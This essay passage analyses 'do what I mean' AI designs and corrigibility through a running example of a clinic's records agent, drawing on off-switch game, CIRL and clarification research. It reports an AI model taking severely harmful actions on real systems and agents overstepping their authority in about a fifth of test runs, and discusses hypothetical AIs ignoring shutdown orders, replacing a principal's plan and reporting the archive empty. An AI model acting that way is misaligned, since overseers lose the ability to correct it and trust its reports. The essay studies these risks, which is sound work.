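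Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain this way. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Inferring Anthropic's intentions more accurately might not have been enough to stop it.

### When there is no intention to read

Anthropic presumably hadn't planned for a model reaching a real company by accident, but it was clear what Anthropic would want. People's general wishes apply to many situations they have never imagined. For example, the manager has never considered whether the agent should publish her patients' records, but she certainly doesn't want it to.

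She lacks an intention only when nothing she has said or wants settles the question, as with the counselling notes. If the agent merges them into the main records, receptionists may be able to read what patients said in confidence, but if it keeps them apart, a doctor may miss an important warning. She cares about both privacy and safety, and has never had to weigh them against each other here.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller example when they checked their automated judge. A simulated user had asked an AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer decided that this went beyond the request, but the AI judge rated it as within scope. The test treats the simulated user's fixed intention as the right answer, but a real performer might never have thought about ticket tiers.

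In 2025, a critic of intent-based designs argued that such gaps are everywhere because almost any instruction is ambiguous. An AI must decide how far to go and what trade-offs to accept, in ways its developers would endorse. It can ask for clarification, but the answers will also be ambiguous, so it must judge when to stop asking and act. When two instructions conflict, it must predict how its developers would settle the conflict, even in extreme cases they have never encountered. It must also distinguish what they want at the moment from what they would endorse on reflection, and refuse requests that would be terrible by their own standards.

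The critic concludes that an AI able to do all this would in effect pursue its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that fell short would eventually do something they didn't want. On this view, following people's intentions isn't a safe halfway point between obeying their words and acting on their deepest values.

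Herd, who defends instruction-following designs, replied that he largely agrees about long-term intentions, because people don't have many. His narrower proposal is that the AI should follow instructions as the person giving them meant them in the short term, and rely on an intention only where one exists. The critic doubted that this avoids the problem. If a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries the instructions, for example, the AI still has to decide whose intentions count.

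Herd's reply is partly right. People do form short-term intentions, and an AI can follow many of them without a theory of what its user would want after years of reflection. The manager knows she wants the dates corrected, and the agent can correct them without knowing her whole philosophy of medicine.

But a principal may have no intention for a situation they did not foresee. The AI then has to recognise this and still decide what to do. It can miss this if it uses Bayes' rule, because the probabilities it assigns to the intentions on its list always add up to 1, even if the principal has none of them.

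Suppose the manager writes, "Combine all the records from both practices." The agent considers two possibilities: she wants the counselling notes merged (prior 0.6), or she wants them kept separate (prior 0.4). It estimates that she would write this sentence with probability 0.5 if she wanted them merged and 0.1 if she wanted them separate. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.30 and 0.04, so the agent is 88% sure that she wants them merged.

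The result changes if the agent also considers that she may never have thought about the notes. She has never seen the other practice's system, so the agent gives this possibility a prior of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 between the other two in the same proportions as before. If she hasn't thought about the notes, she would write the sentence with probability 0.5. The products are now 0.015 for merging, 0.002 for keeping the notes apart and 0.475 for having no view, so the probability that she has no view is about 97%. The agent was confident earlier only because it had left that possibility out.

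An AI can therefore infer that an intention is missing, provided it considers the possibility. But it can't work out from this what to do with the notes. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent should infer helpful steps but "should not invent new authority". This rule is sensible when an agent is considering an extra action, such as posting on a forum, but it helps less when both options have consequences, as with merging the notes or keeping them apart.

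### Whether more capable models would do better

More capable models will probably misread people less. A model that knows how clinics combine their records is more likely to realise that "clean up" could refer to the formatting. Kanchi's results are some evidence of progress, and so is a test in which Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave on real systems.

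Other evidence suggests that general ability isn't enough, because an agent can be very good at finishing tasks and still be poor at judging their limits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, letting the models reason for longer left the rate of overstepping almost unchanged, at 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high. With more effort, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among configurations that completed 93 to 97% of their tasks, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

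Even a more capable AI can't recover an intention that the manager never formed. A defender might answer that a very capable AI could predict what she would say if someone explained the situation, and that this is just as good. That is true for many small choices, such as which font the merged records should use. She has never considered the question, but she would accept any readable font.

For the counselling notes, however, the AI would be predicting a decision that she hasn't made and might find difficult. If it acts on the prediction, it makes the decision for her, and if it has itself overlooked a consideration, it could even confidently disobey her and be wrong. More capable agents will probably face more of these decisions, because people will give them larger jobs. An agent that combines two practices has to make thousands of choices, and the manager may have thought about only a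 dozen of them.

Some of these choices can't safely be left to trial and error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". He asks whether advanced AIs will reject opportunities to do catastrophic harm, such as seizing power. Developers can't test this directly, because a failed test could be the catastrophe, so they have to rely on how the AI behaves in situations that are safe to test. As AIs become more capable, fewer situations are safe, and there are some that developers can't yet create, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer.

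Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get such things right the first time. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one.

Misread instructions are usually less serious than the failures Carlsmith has in mind, and in many cases mistakes are tolerable. The manager could prevent much of the harm from a misread "clean up" by having the agent practise on a copy of the archive and by keeping backups. These precautions help less with actions she can't reverse, such as sending confidential notes to every doctor in the area, and practice on today's archive won't expose the agent to the unusual files of the next clinic she takes over.

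### Recognising a new situation

The robot in the lava example could recognise novelty easily because it had a record of what its training maps contained, and lava wasn't included. A language model's training data covers almost every subject, and every word of "clean up the new records" is familiar to it, but their relation to the manager's purpose has changed. An agent may also receive its information in a form that hides the change, as the robot did when the classifier labelled lava as something else. A report that lists only "12,000 patient records" won't show that some are counselling notes.

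Even when the signs are visible, an agent can explain them away. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to read them as evidence of a real system. The model could apparently recognise the signs, but it read them differently during a task that gave it a reason to continue.

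Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, since more careful agents may simply have asked more. Agents also often asked too late. In 68% of the 313 runs where the agent both asked the user something and overstepped, it asked only after it had already overstepped.

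*Inverse Reward Design* suggests that an agent check whether the readings of an instruction that fit its past experience equally well would have it do different things now. Both readings of "clean up" lead to the same work on an ordinary folder but to different work on the new practice's records, so the agent has a reason to slow down when it reaches those records. Checking only whether a situation is new would not be very useful, because every day brings new patients and new files, and most of them don't matter.

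It could then do only what every plausible reading allows, choose a step it can undo, or ask the manager, though if it asks about everything she may stop reading the questions. Judging each action by its worst case is also a problem, because with enough readings on the list, every option, including doing nothing, looks terrible under one of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a fallback for their robot when it had too little information. With one setting, it tended to stay where it was. With another, it tried to behave as it had in training. The second setting worked best in their preliminary comparison, probably because the new maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary. For the clinic's agent, behaving as it had in training would mean deleting the duplicates.

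The manager could choose the fallback herself, for example by telling the agent to leave any unfamiliar kind of file where it is and add it to a list for her. She would still have no view on counselling notes, but she would have a real intention about files she hadn't thought of, and the agent could follow it whenever it recognised such a file.

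## When acting on deeper wants becomes overriding the principal

The manager tells the agent to delete the clinic's old records. The agent understands exactly what she means but, unlike her, it knows that doctors still use some of them. If it keeps those because it thinks she would want that if she knew, it overrides her. Nothing in the design clearly forbids this, since the agent's job is to do what she wants and it may well be right about what she would want.

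### From reading an order to replacing it

Yudkowsky sorts versions of DWIM into six levels by how much the AI knows about its user. At the lowest level, the AI knows nothing about human intentions. If someone asks it to cure a cancer, it may propose a plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient, so the user has to check every plan for such side effects. One level up, at "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", it has a general idea of what people care about, including health, so the user has less to veto. At "Do What You Know I Understood", it also models the user's beliefs and can report where it expects a different result from a plan than she does.

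At "Do What I Know I Mean", the AI also has a psychological model of the user, good enough for it to guess that she wants the cancer cured because she cares about the patient. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the AI extrapolates a little and notices when she is trying something she might reconsider if she knew more. The top level is extrapolated volition, where the AI does what she would have told it to do if she were as smart as it is.

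At the levels up to "Do What I Know I Mean", the clinic's agent tries to discover something already true of the manager, such as what she expects or cares about. At the next level, it predicts a change of mind that hasn't happened. If it acts on that prediction, it replaces her instruction instead of interpreting it. Yudkowsky advises that an AI at this level warn the user rather than do what she supposedly would have said, unless people have a lot of trust in its model of her.

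An agent can catch the manager's factual mistake without a theory of her deeper wants. She expects the deletion to remove duplicates, while the agent expects it to remove two real patients, and an agent at "Do What You Know I Understood" can report that difference. Yudkowsky thinks the higher levels would be harder to train and more likely to break, though less so if the AI uses them only to flag problems. He also worries that users may stop checking the plans of an AI that is right 99% of the time, even though it would need to be right far more often for that to be safe.

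### When disobedience pays

There is a mathematical case for letting an AI act on its own estimate of what someone wants. Milli and colleagues, who defined the autonomy advantage, also define a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the human ordered. The human in their model knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The value of an action a is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features, such as its cost and speed, and θ lists how much she cares about each one. The robot can see the features but has to learn θ from her orders. She is noisily rational, so

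P(order a) ∝ exp(θ·φ(a) / β)

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of its role in the earlier formulas.

The optimal robot works out which values of θ are likely given all her orders so far, and takes the action with the highest expected value. On average it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues also prove that it obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order is the best action under her true θ, so the robot considers only values of θ under which all her orders are best, including the latest one. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise them, and it gains by disobeying those orders and following only the correct ones.

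In the simulations, the human chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, with β set to 2. The robot used a simplified method that picked the θ under which the human's past orders were most likely. As it learned, it obeyed less often and its advantage over blind obedience grew. Humans who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot, but it took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were poorer evidence.

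### A reason the robot can't see

All of this assumes that the robot's list of features includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the clinic's agent compares three places to store the old records and scores each for cheapness and speed. One place scores −1 on both, another 0 on both and the last +1 on both. The manager tells the agent to use the middle one. No weighting of cheapness and speed can make that place the single best, because any weighting that puts it above one of the others puts it below the third. The agent therefore concludes that she has made a mistake and picks another place. But she chose it because it is the only one where the clinic controls who can enter the building, and the agent has no feature for that.

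Milli and colleagues use the same scores to show that such a robot will never follow this kind of order. When they removed features from the robot's model in the simulations, it disobeyed too much, and its advantage over a robot that did whatever the human said could become negative. Adding irrelevant features had a much milder effect. The robot obeyed more than it needed to while it was learning, but it still reached the maximum advantage. Designers who aren't sure what people care about should therefore give the robot too many features rather than too few.

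This seems to me the paper's most important result for DWIM, because people care about many things they never mention, often including making a decision themselves. If the agent's model of the manager leaves out that wish, the agent will find every order she gives on a matter she wants to decide herself a little harder to explain, and it will be a little too ready to correct her.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how well its model explains them. If the model often fails to explain them, it is probably missing some features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

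However, Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check can miss other faults. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a robot tries to serve a human's goals but has to learn them from her behaviour.) Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. During the trial period, the human always orders the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect. Afterwards, the robot chooses the action itself and does the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

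### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

An AI can propose a plan and let a person decide, instead of simply obeying or acting alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

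Suppose the clinic's agent has a plan that is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent waits, and the manager knows which case she is in but makes the wrong choice with probability e, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 whenever e is below 1/3. So the agent should defer even to a manager who is wrong 30% of the time, because she will still stop most of the bad plans.

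Now suppose the agent has studied the matter and is 98% sure that the plan is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 9.4, and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 4%. A manager who makes the wrong choice one time in ten was well worth consulting before, but by the agent's estimate, consulting her is now worse than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting for her to approve its plan, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. It can reason that she will stop the plan only if stopping is better for her, which is what it wants too. But a robot that is certain what the plan is worth has reason to wait only if she is rational. They accept that deferring can sometimes be wrong, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child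 switch it off.

When the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

incentive to wait = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to approve a plan as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, provided she tends to approve better plans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the standard model of human error typically unrealistic. It shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the robot's beliefs and the human's pattern of errors.

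The robot has to use its own estimate of the odds, which may be wrong. If the plan is really good only 80% of the time and the manager makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 on average. A robot that is wrongly 98% sure the plan is good will go ahead without her, believing it is saving her from her own mistakes, and get an average of only 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective.

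The game also treats the human's errors as random noise, which is a poor description of a false belief. Let x be the chance that the manager blocks the plan when it is good, and y the chance that she approves it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − x) − 4y. Suppose the bad case is that some of the matching records belong to different patients, and she is sure that they never do. She will approve the plan either way, so x is 0, y is 1, and waiting is worth 4, the same as acting without her. Her approval gives the agent no information, so her off switch doesn't protect patients from her mistake.

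### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original game gives the human all the information the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI can have good reason not to defer, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI wants only what is best for her.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI doesn't know which. It has some code for the job, which it can see is either legacy code made for 1.0 or modern code made for 2.0, while the user can't see this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

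| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, a user on 1.0 should refuse, because she risks a crash, and a user on 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can get without talking to each other. The AI has a good reason to bypass the user, because it knows the legacy code can't crash her computer, but she doesn't know that.

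Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows need never defer. Wanting to help may therefore not be enough to keep a very capable AI correctable, because the more it knows, the fewer reasons it has to consult anyone. Limiting what the AI knows isn't a reliable answer, because in some of their games, giving the AI less information makes it defer less, as does giving the human more.

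But in the file example, the manager and the agent could also tell each other what they know. They would then run the code only when it fits the system, and their average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than either policy. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So if the agent can explain the whole situation to the manager, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to her, assuming, as the model does, that she is rational and that explaining takes no time or effort. Limited communication is less dependable, and in some games it makes the AI defer less than it would with no communication.

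### A sincere AI with the wrong goal

Carey mainly worries about an AI that is uncertain about the right things but has an error somewhere else. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

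The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It can learn about θ from the human's orders, but its error isn't about θ, so learning doesn't correct it. If she orders it to shut down, it treats the order as more information about θ, and its choice doesn't change. The faulty AI meets the bad value of θ in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average payoff is negative whatever the human does.

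The principal can prevent harm if the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. She orders the safe action, and if the AI takes the risky one anyway, she shuts it down before any harm occurs. Her payoff is 1 in the 90% of games where the AI works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the shutdown button if it can find a way. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an AI that has no incentive to remove or evade it.

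A sign error in a formula is a crude example, and nobody writes out a language model's goals that way. But Carey notes that many other mistakes in the AI's model, including wrong priors, would have similar effects. A DWIM AI's willingness to be corrected therefore shouldn't depend entirely on its model of the principal, because that model may be what needs correcting.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the problem can arise in a task as ordinary as building with blocks. A person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the person places the third, and the robot places the last. The person's shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

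The robot assumes that the person chooses blocks as if she were building alone. Under that assumption, she would always put her block at the side if she wanted her own shape, and would do so half the time if she wanted the other one. So when she puts it at the side, the robot's probability for her shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side and built the same wrong shape. Once the robot's initial probability for the wrong goal is above 2/3, it will build the wrong shape wherever she puts her block.

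Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate message, much as a listener considers the words a speaker didn't choose. A block on top makes sense only for the other shape, so a person who wanted that shape would have put her block there. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants both blocks at the side. If the person is sufficiently rational, her moves can then overturn any belief the robot starts with.

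This is encouraging because it means better inference can sometimes make an AI easier to correct. But the proof covers only problems in which every goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by sending it, and the robot's list of possible goals already includes the right one. Unlike the manager, the person in the example also can't say "no". If the manager says it, whether the agent stops depends on how it interprets her.

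### The man on the unsafe bridge

The idea that stopping someone can serve what that person wants is much older than AI. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. Mill argues that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

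This fits the manager's factual mistake well. She wants the duplicates gone and doesn't want to lose anyone's records, just as the man wants to reach the other bank and doesn't want to drown. If the agent has established that the records in each of the two odd pairs belong to different people, and if the deletion is permanent and it can't reach her before the deletion runs, then leaving those pairs alone serves the purpose she already has.

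But when there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. The same reasoning applies to the order to delete the old records. Losing them might harm a patient one day, but the manager may think the savings and the privacy are worth that risk. The agent doesn't know whether hearing about the doctors would change her mind.

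Even if the agent has watched the manager for years and has good grounds for being nearly certain that she would cancel the order, it needs to know more about her than Mill's rescuer needs to know about the person he stops. The rescuer needs to know only that the bridge is unsafe, since practically everyone wants to stay out of the river. The agent would need to know how this particular manager weighs patient care against money and privacy, and she may not have settled that herself.

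The example also justifies only a brief stop. Mill's rescuer turns the man back from the bridge and can then explain why, leaving the man free to look for another way across or go home. The example doesn't justify taking him somewhere else because the rescuer thinks he would like it better. An agent acts like the rescuer when it holds back the two odd pairs and tells the manager. If it instead moves the old records to a system of its own choosing and reports the archive empty, it has replaced her plan with its own, and she may not find out.

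The difference matters most when the agent is wrong. Suppose that a harmful deletion costs 100 and that a needless pause costs 1. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the order is harmful exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If the agent substitutes its own plan, and doing so wrongly costs 50, the chance has to exceed 50/150, or a third. An agent with a fairly high rate of false alarms can therefore be useful if it only pauses, and a menace if it acts on every alarm. (A pause isn't always cheap. Stopping halfway through the transfer of a patient's prescriptions could be worse than either finishing or never starting.)

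Declining to do something is also different from preventing it. If the manager comes back and starts deleting the old records by hand, an agent that locks her out goes much further than one that refused to delete them for her.

### An AI that is sure what you want

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, thinks that an AI built to serve people's wants will eventually stop listening to them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose instead that developers build AI systems whose overriding goal is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them.

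In the comments on Harms's earlier essays about this idea, Herd suggested that such an AI wants whatever its principal wants at the time. Harms disagreed. He imagined that on Monday he wants to be someone who will enjoy exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. In his view, a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his brain alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI that did what he wanted might make the change because he wants the result.

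He then asked what makes a command special in Herd's design. If a command matters only as evidence of what the principal wants, a note in his diary or a direct scan of his brain is evidence too. An AI that had read his innermost desires that way, and was confident it knew them better than he did, wouldn't shut down when he told it to, because shutting down would be a poor way to satisfy them.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the clinic's agent is 99.9% sure that the manager would, on reflection, want it to continue with some job. She tells it to stop. The agent thinks she is 50 times as likely to give this order if she wouldn't want the job done as she is if she would. The odds in favour of continuing fall from 999:1 to 999:50, which still leaves it about 95% sure, so it carries on even though it understood her order and took it seriously as evidence.

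Herd thought it would be fine for an AI to do what he wants rather than what he says, but only if it used exactly the right definition of "what I want", which would be very hard to convey. He preferred that the AI guess at his wants as little as possible. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he said that the AI shouldn't even want to be helpful, because that would leave it to decide what "helpful" means. Its only basic motivation should be to keep taking and following commands. Such an AI would interpret the word "stop" and then stop, without considering whether stopping would be good for the person who said it.

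This version of DWIM largely avoids Harms's objection, but it loses most of the protection against mistaken aims. If the manager confirms the order to delete the old records, the AI deletes them. Herd acknowledges that his approach leaves much of the difficulty to the people in charge, which he thinks could turn out very badly.

Making the AI less certain may only postpone the problem. An AI that defers because it isn't sure what people want also has a reason to study them until it is sure, and after that it has no reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of it in their own game, where the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

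Some people think this objection asks for the impossible. They argue that an AI that has correctly worked out what humans value would do at least as well without their corrections, and that no rational agent could keep deferring to people it knows to be confused. That is fair if the AI is right about what humans value, but people want an off switch in case it's wrong. A faulty AI like Carey's can be just as confident as a correct one, so the manager can't tell from its refusal whether it is right.

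### Whether perfect obedience means sharing someone's values

Another argument is that following instructions and sharing values may not differ. People want an AI that does what they mean, and what they mean depends on what they value. If an AI understood its principal's values perfectly and always acted on them, it would behave as if the values were its own. On this view, it would also be corrigible, because every instruction would include an unspoken condition that the AI stop if asked.

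A person may not have a single set of values for the AI to share. Someone who keeps trying to give up smoking may really want to stop, with each cigarette a lapse, or she may really want to smoke and be trying to stop because of what other people think. An AI can't act on both interpretations. People also differ in how much initiative they would welcome. Someone who asks for coffee probably doesn't want the AI to reorganise her life so that she sleeps better and no longer needs any, even if that would make her healthier.

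An instruction to stop may also have an unspoken condition. Suppose the manager tells the agent to stop because she wrongly believes that it is deleting the wrong folder. It should stop if she means "stop if I ask", but continue if she means "stop if I ask, unless I am wrong about the facts". An AI with all her values would have to know how much she cares about being in charge, apart from the results it gets her. If it underestimated this even slightly, it would stop for her most of the time but refuse when it was most confident that she was wrong.

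Imperfect versions of the two designs go wrong in different ways, even if the argument is right about a perfect AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error, because it doesn't require the AI to have long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue with all its power. Suppose the clinic's agent slightly overestimates how much the manager cares about storage costs. If its job is to advance her values, it may search every archive in the clinic for things to delete. If its job is to follow her instructions, it makes a poor choice in the task she gave it and then waits for the next one, which gives her a chance to notice. She can correct it by being more specific, without explaining her whole outlook.

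### The best case for overriding

An AI that never overrides anyone can do no better than its orders allow. Some people make poor decisions. In the example with the plan worth +10 or −20, deferring to a manager who chose wrongly 40% of the time would be worth only 3.2, less than the agent would achieve alone. As AI systems come to know more, there will probably be more cases in which they are right and their principals are wrong, which would make strict obedience more harmful. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, but in the long term should decide intelligently when to obey.

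The case is strongest when other people would suffer from the mistake. Suppose the manager is on a long flight, the deletion runs tonight with no backup, and the agent has just found from the photographs that one of the "duplicates" belongs to a different woman, who has a serious allergy. Following orders would be a poor defense for deleting her record. Any decent clerk would keep it, and the manager would be appalled to learn that the clerk had deleted it.

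But the argument only works if the AI's confidence is justified, and there is little reason to assume that of current agents. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped their authority in about a fifth of runs, and that more reasoning barely helped. Most of the benefit also comes from the mildest kind of override. An agent that leaves one record alone until the manager lands prevents the harm with almost no downside, and it doesn't need to be trusted with larger overrides.

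When the manager lands, the agent can show her the two photographs. If she repeats the order after seeing them, the agent can no longer refuse on the grounds that she really wants something else. It would have to refuse for the sake of the woman with the allergy, and an AI designed only to do what the manager wants has no reason to do that.

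## What asking, warning and confirming add

The manager isn't usually on a flight, so the agent can normally talk to her before it deletes anything. Seth Herd makes this part of his "do what I mean and check" design, which he first described in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023). In a comment there, he said the AI should infer what its principal means, then check with the principal if it has conflicting readings of the instruction or if the consequences it predicts go past a threshold the principal has set.

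This is the strongest repair of the argument for DWIM, because the threshold applies even when the AI has no doubt about what the principal means. After a year with the manager, the clinic's agent may be 99% sure that she wants every match deleted. It would still check, because permanently deleting thousands of records would exceed any sensible threshold. Herd expects the AI to learn a person's likely intentions over time, but he would still have it check almost as strictly before carrying out consequential plans.

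### The good employee

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd compares a "do what I mean" AI to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If the boss wants a European division, the employee brings back possible plans before committing to one, because each plan has side effects the boss may care about, and spending the whole budget at once would leave the boss unable to change course.

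The employee may also be quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation. They still don't arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision.

The vacation example is a good answer to the worry about overriding. The employee's theory about the boss may well be right, and they can use it to make a suggestion. Similarly, an agent that suspects the manager would drop her plan for the old records can tell her that doctors use them. It doesn't have to predict how she would weigh patient care against storage costs and privacy, because she can decide that herself.

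But a good employee also knows things the boss doesn't, and this matters more than repeating instructions back. If the agent asks, "Do you want me to delete every match in the archive?", the manager will say yes, because that is what she wants. Herd suggests that the AI predict the results of major requests. If the agent predicts that the deletion will remove two real patients and tells her so, she has a reason to change her mind.

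### When a question is worth asking

An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing what the question is likely to save with what it costs. It should ask when

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance that the instruction is mistaken, L is the loss if the agent carries out a mistaken instruction, r is the chance that the answer reveals the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. The rule assumes that the manager answers in time and that her answer prevents the whole loss.

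Suppose p is 2%, L is 1,000 and c is 5. A question that always revealed the mistake would be worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The table gives invented but plausible values of r for two messages the agent might send.

| Message | Mistake | r | Value of sending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you mean the archive?" | Wording | 95% | 19 |
| "Did you mean the archive?" | Factual | 5% | 1 |
| "Forty of these matches have different insurance numbers." | Factual | 90% | 18 |

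The first message is well worth sending if the manager typed the wrong folder name, but not if she falsely believes that all matches are duplicates, because then she did mean the archive and will say so. That question is worth asking only if the agent thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a factual mistake. For the message about insurance numbers, a chance of about 0.6% is enough.

The comparison slightly undervalues the last message. An agent that has found forty different insurance numbers should think a mistake much more likely than 2%, so telling her is worth more than 18. However, the rule also leaves out the effort of looking the numbers up.

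To catch factual mistakes, the agent has to report where its expectations differ from the manager's, which the middle levels of Yudkowsky's scale already allow. It also has to leave out other details, because the manager would never find the forty insurance numbers in a list of 3,000 matches with every field attached.

If the agent shares her false belief, it won't see any disagreement to report. It could still ask, "How do we know that matching records belong to one patient?", and she might realise that nobody has checked. If the question exposes the mistake 30% of the time, asking it is worth 6, which only just makes up for the interruption.

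### Whether agents ask at the right time

The timing of an answer also matters, because an answer can't change what the agent has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs of 84 tasks, each missing one piece of information. At a set point in each run, a simulated user supplied the missing piece without the agent having to ask. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-use tasks.

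| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that didn't know the goal did almost as well when it learned it early as when it had known it all along, but learning it halfway through was almost useless. Information about where to find the data lost its value more gradually, and seems to have done more harm than good when it came near the end. Gulati and colleagues claim in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results don't support this. On code repair tasks with a missing constraint, agents scored 0.68 when they learned the rule 90% of the way through and 0.56 when they never learned it. Some of these averages rest on only a handful of tasks.

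In a further 300 sessions, agents could decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session and Claude's 50%, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal. It's debatable whether GPT-5.2 asked too much, as Gulati and colleagues say, because every task in those sessions had something missing, though some of the gaps were harmless. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models. The newer agents that Zhang and colleagues tested similarly tended to ask late, only after they had overstepped.

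Earlier tests mostly found that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one in which ten models asked too rarely, especially as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to make up missing details they should have asked for.

Simply telling a model to ask doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They trained a model with a reward for useful questions:

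gain = ln P(right answer | query and user's reply) − ln P(right answer | query alone)

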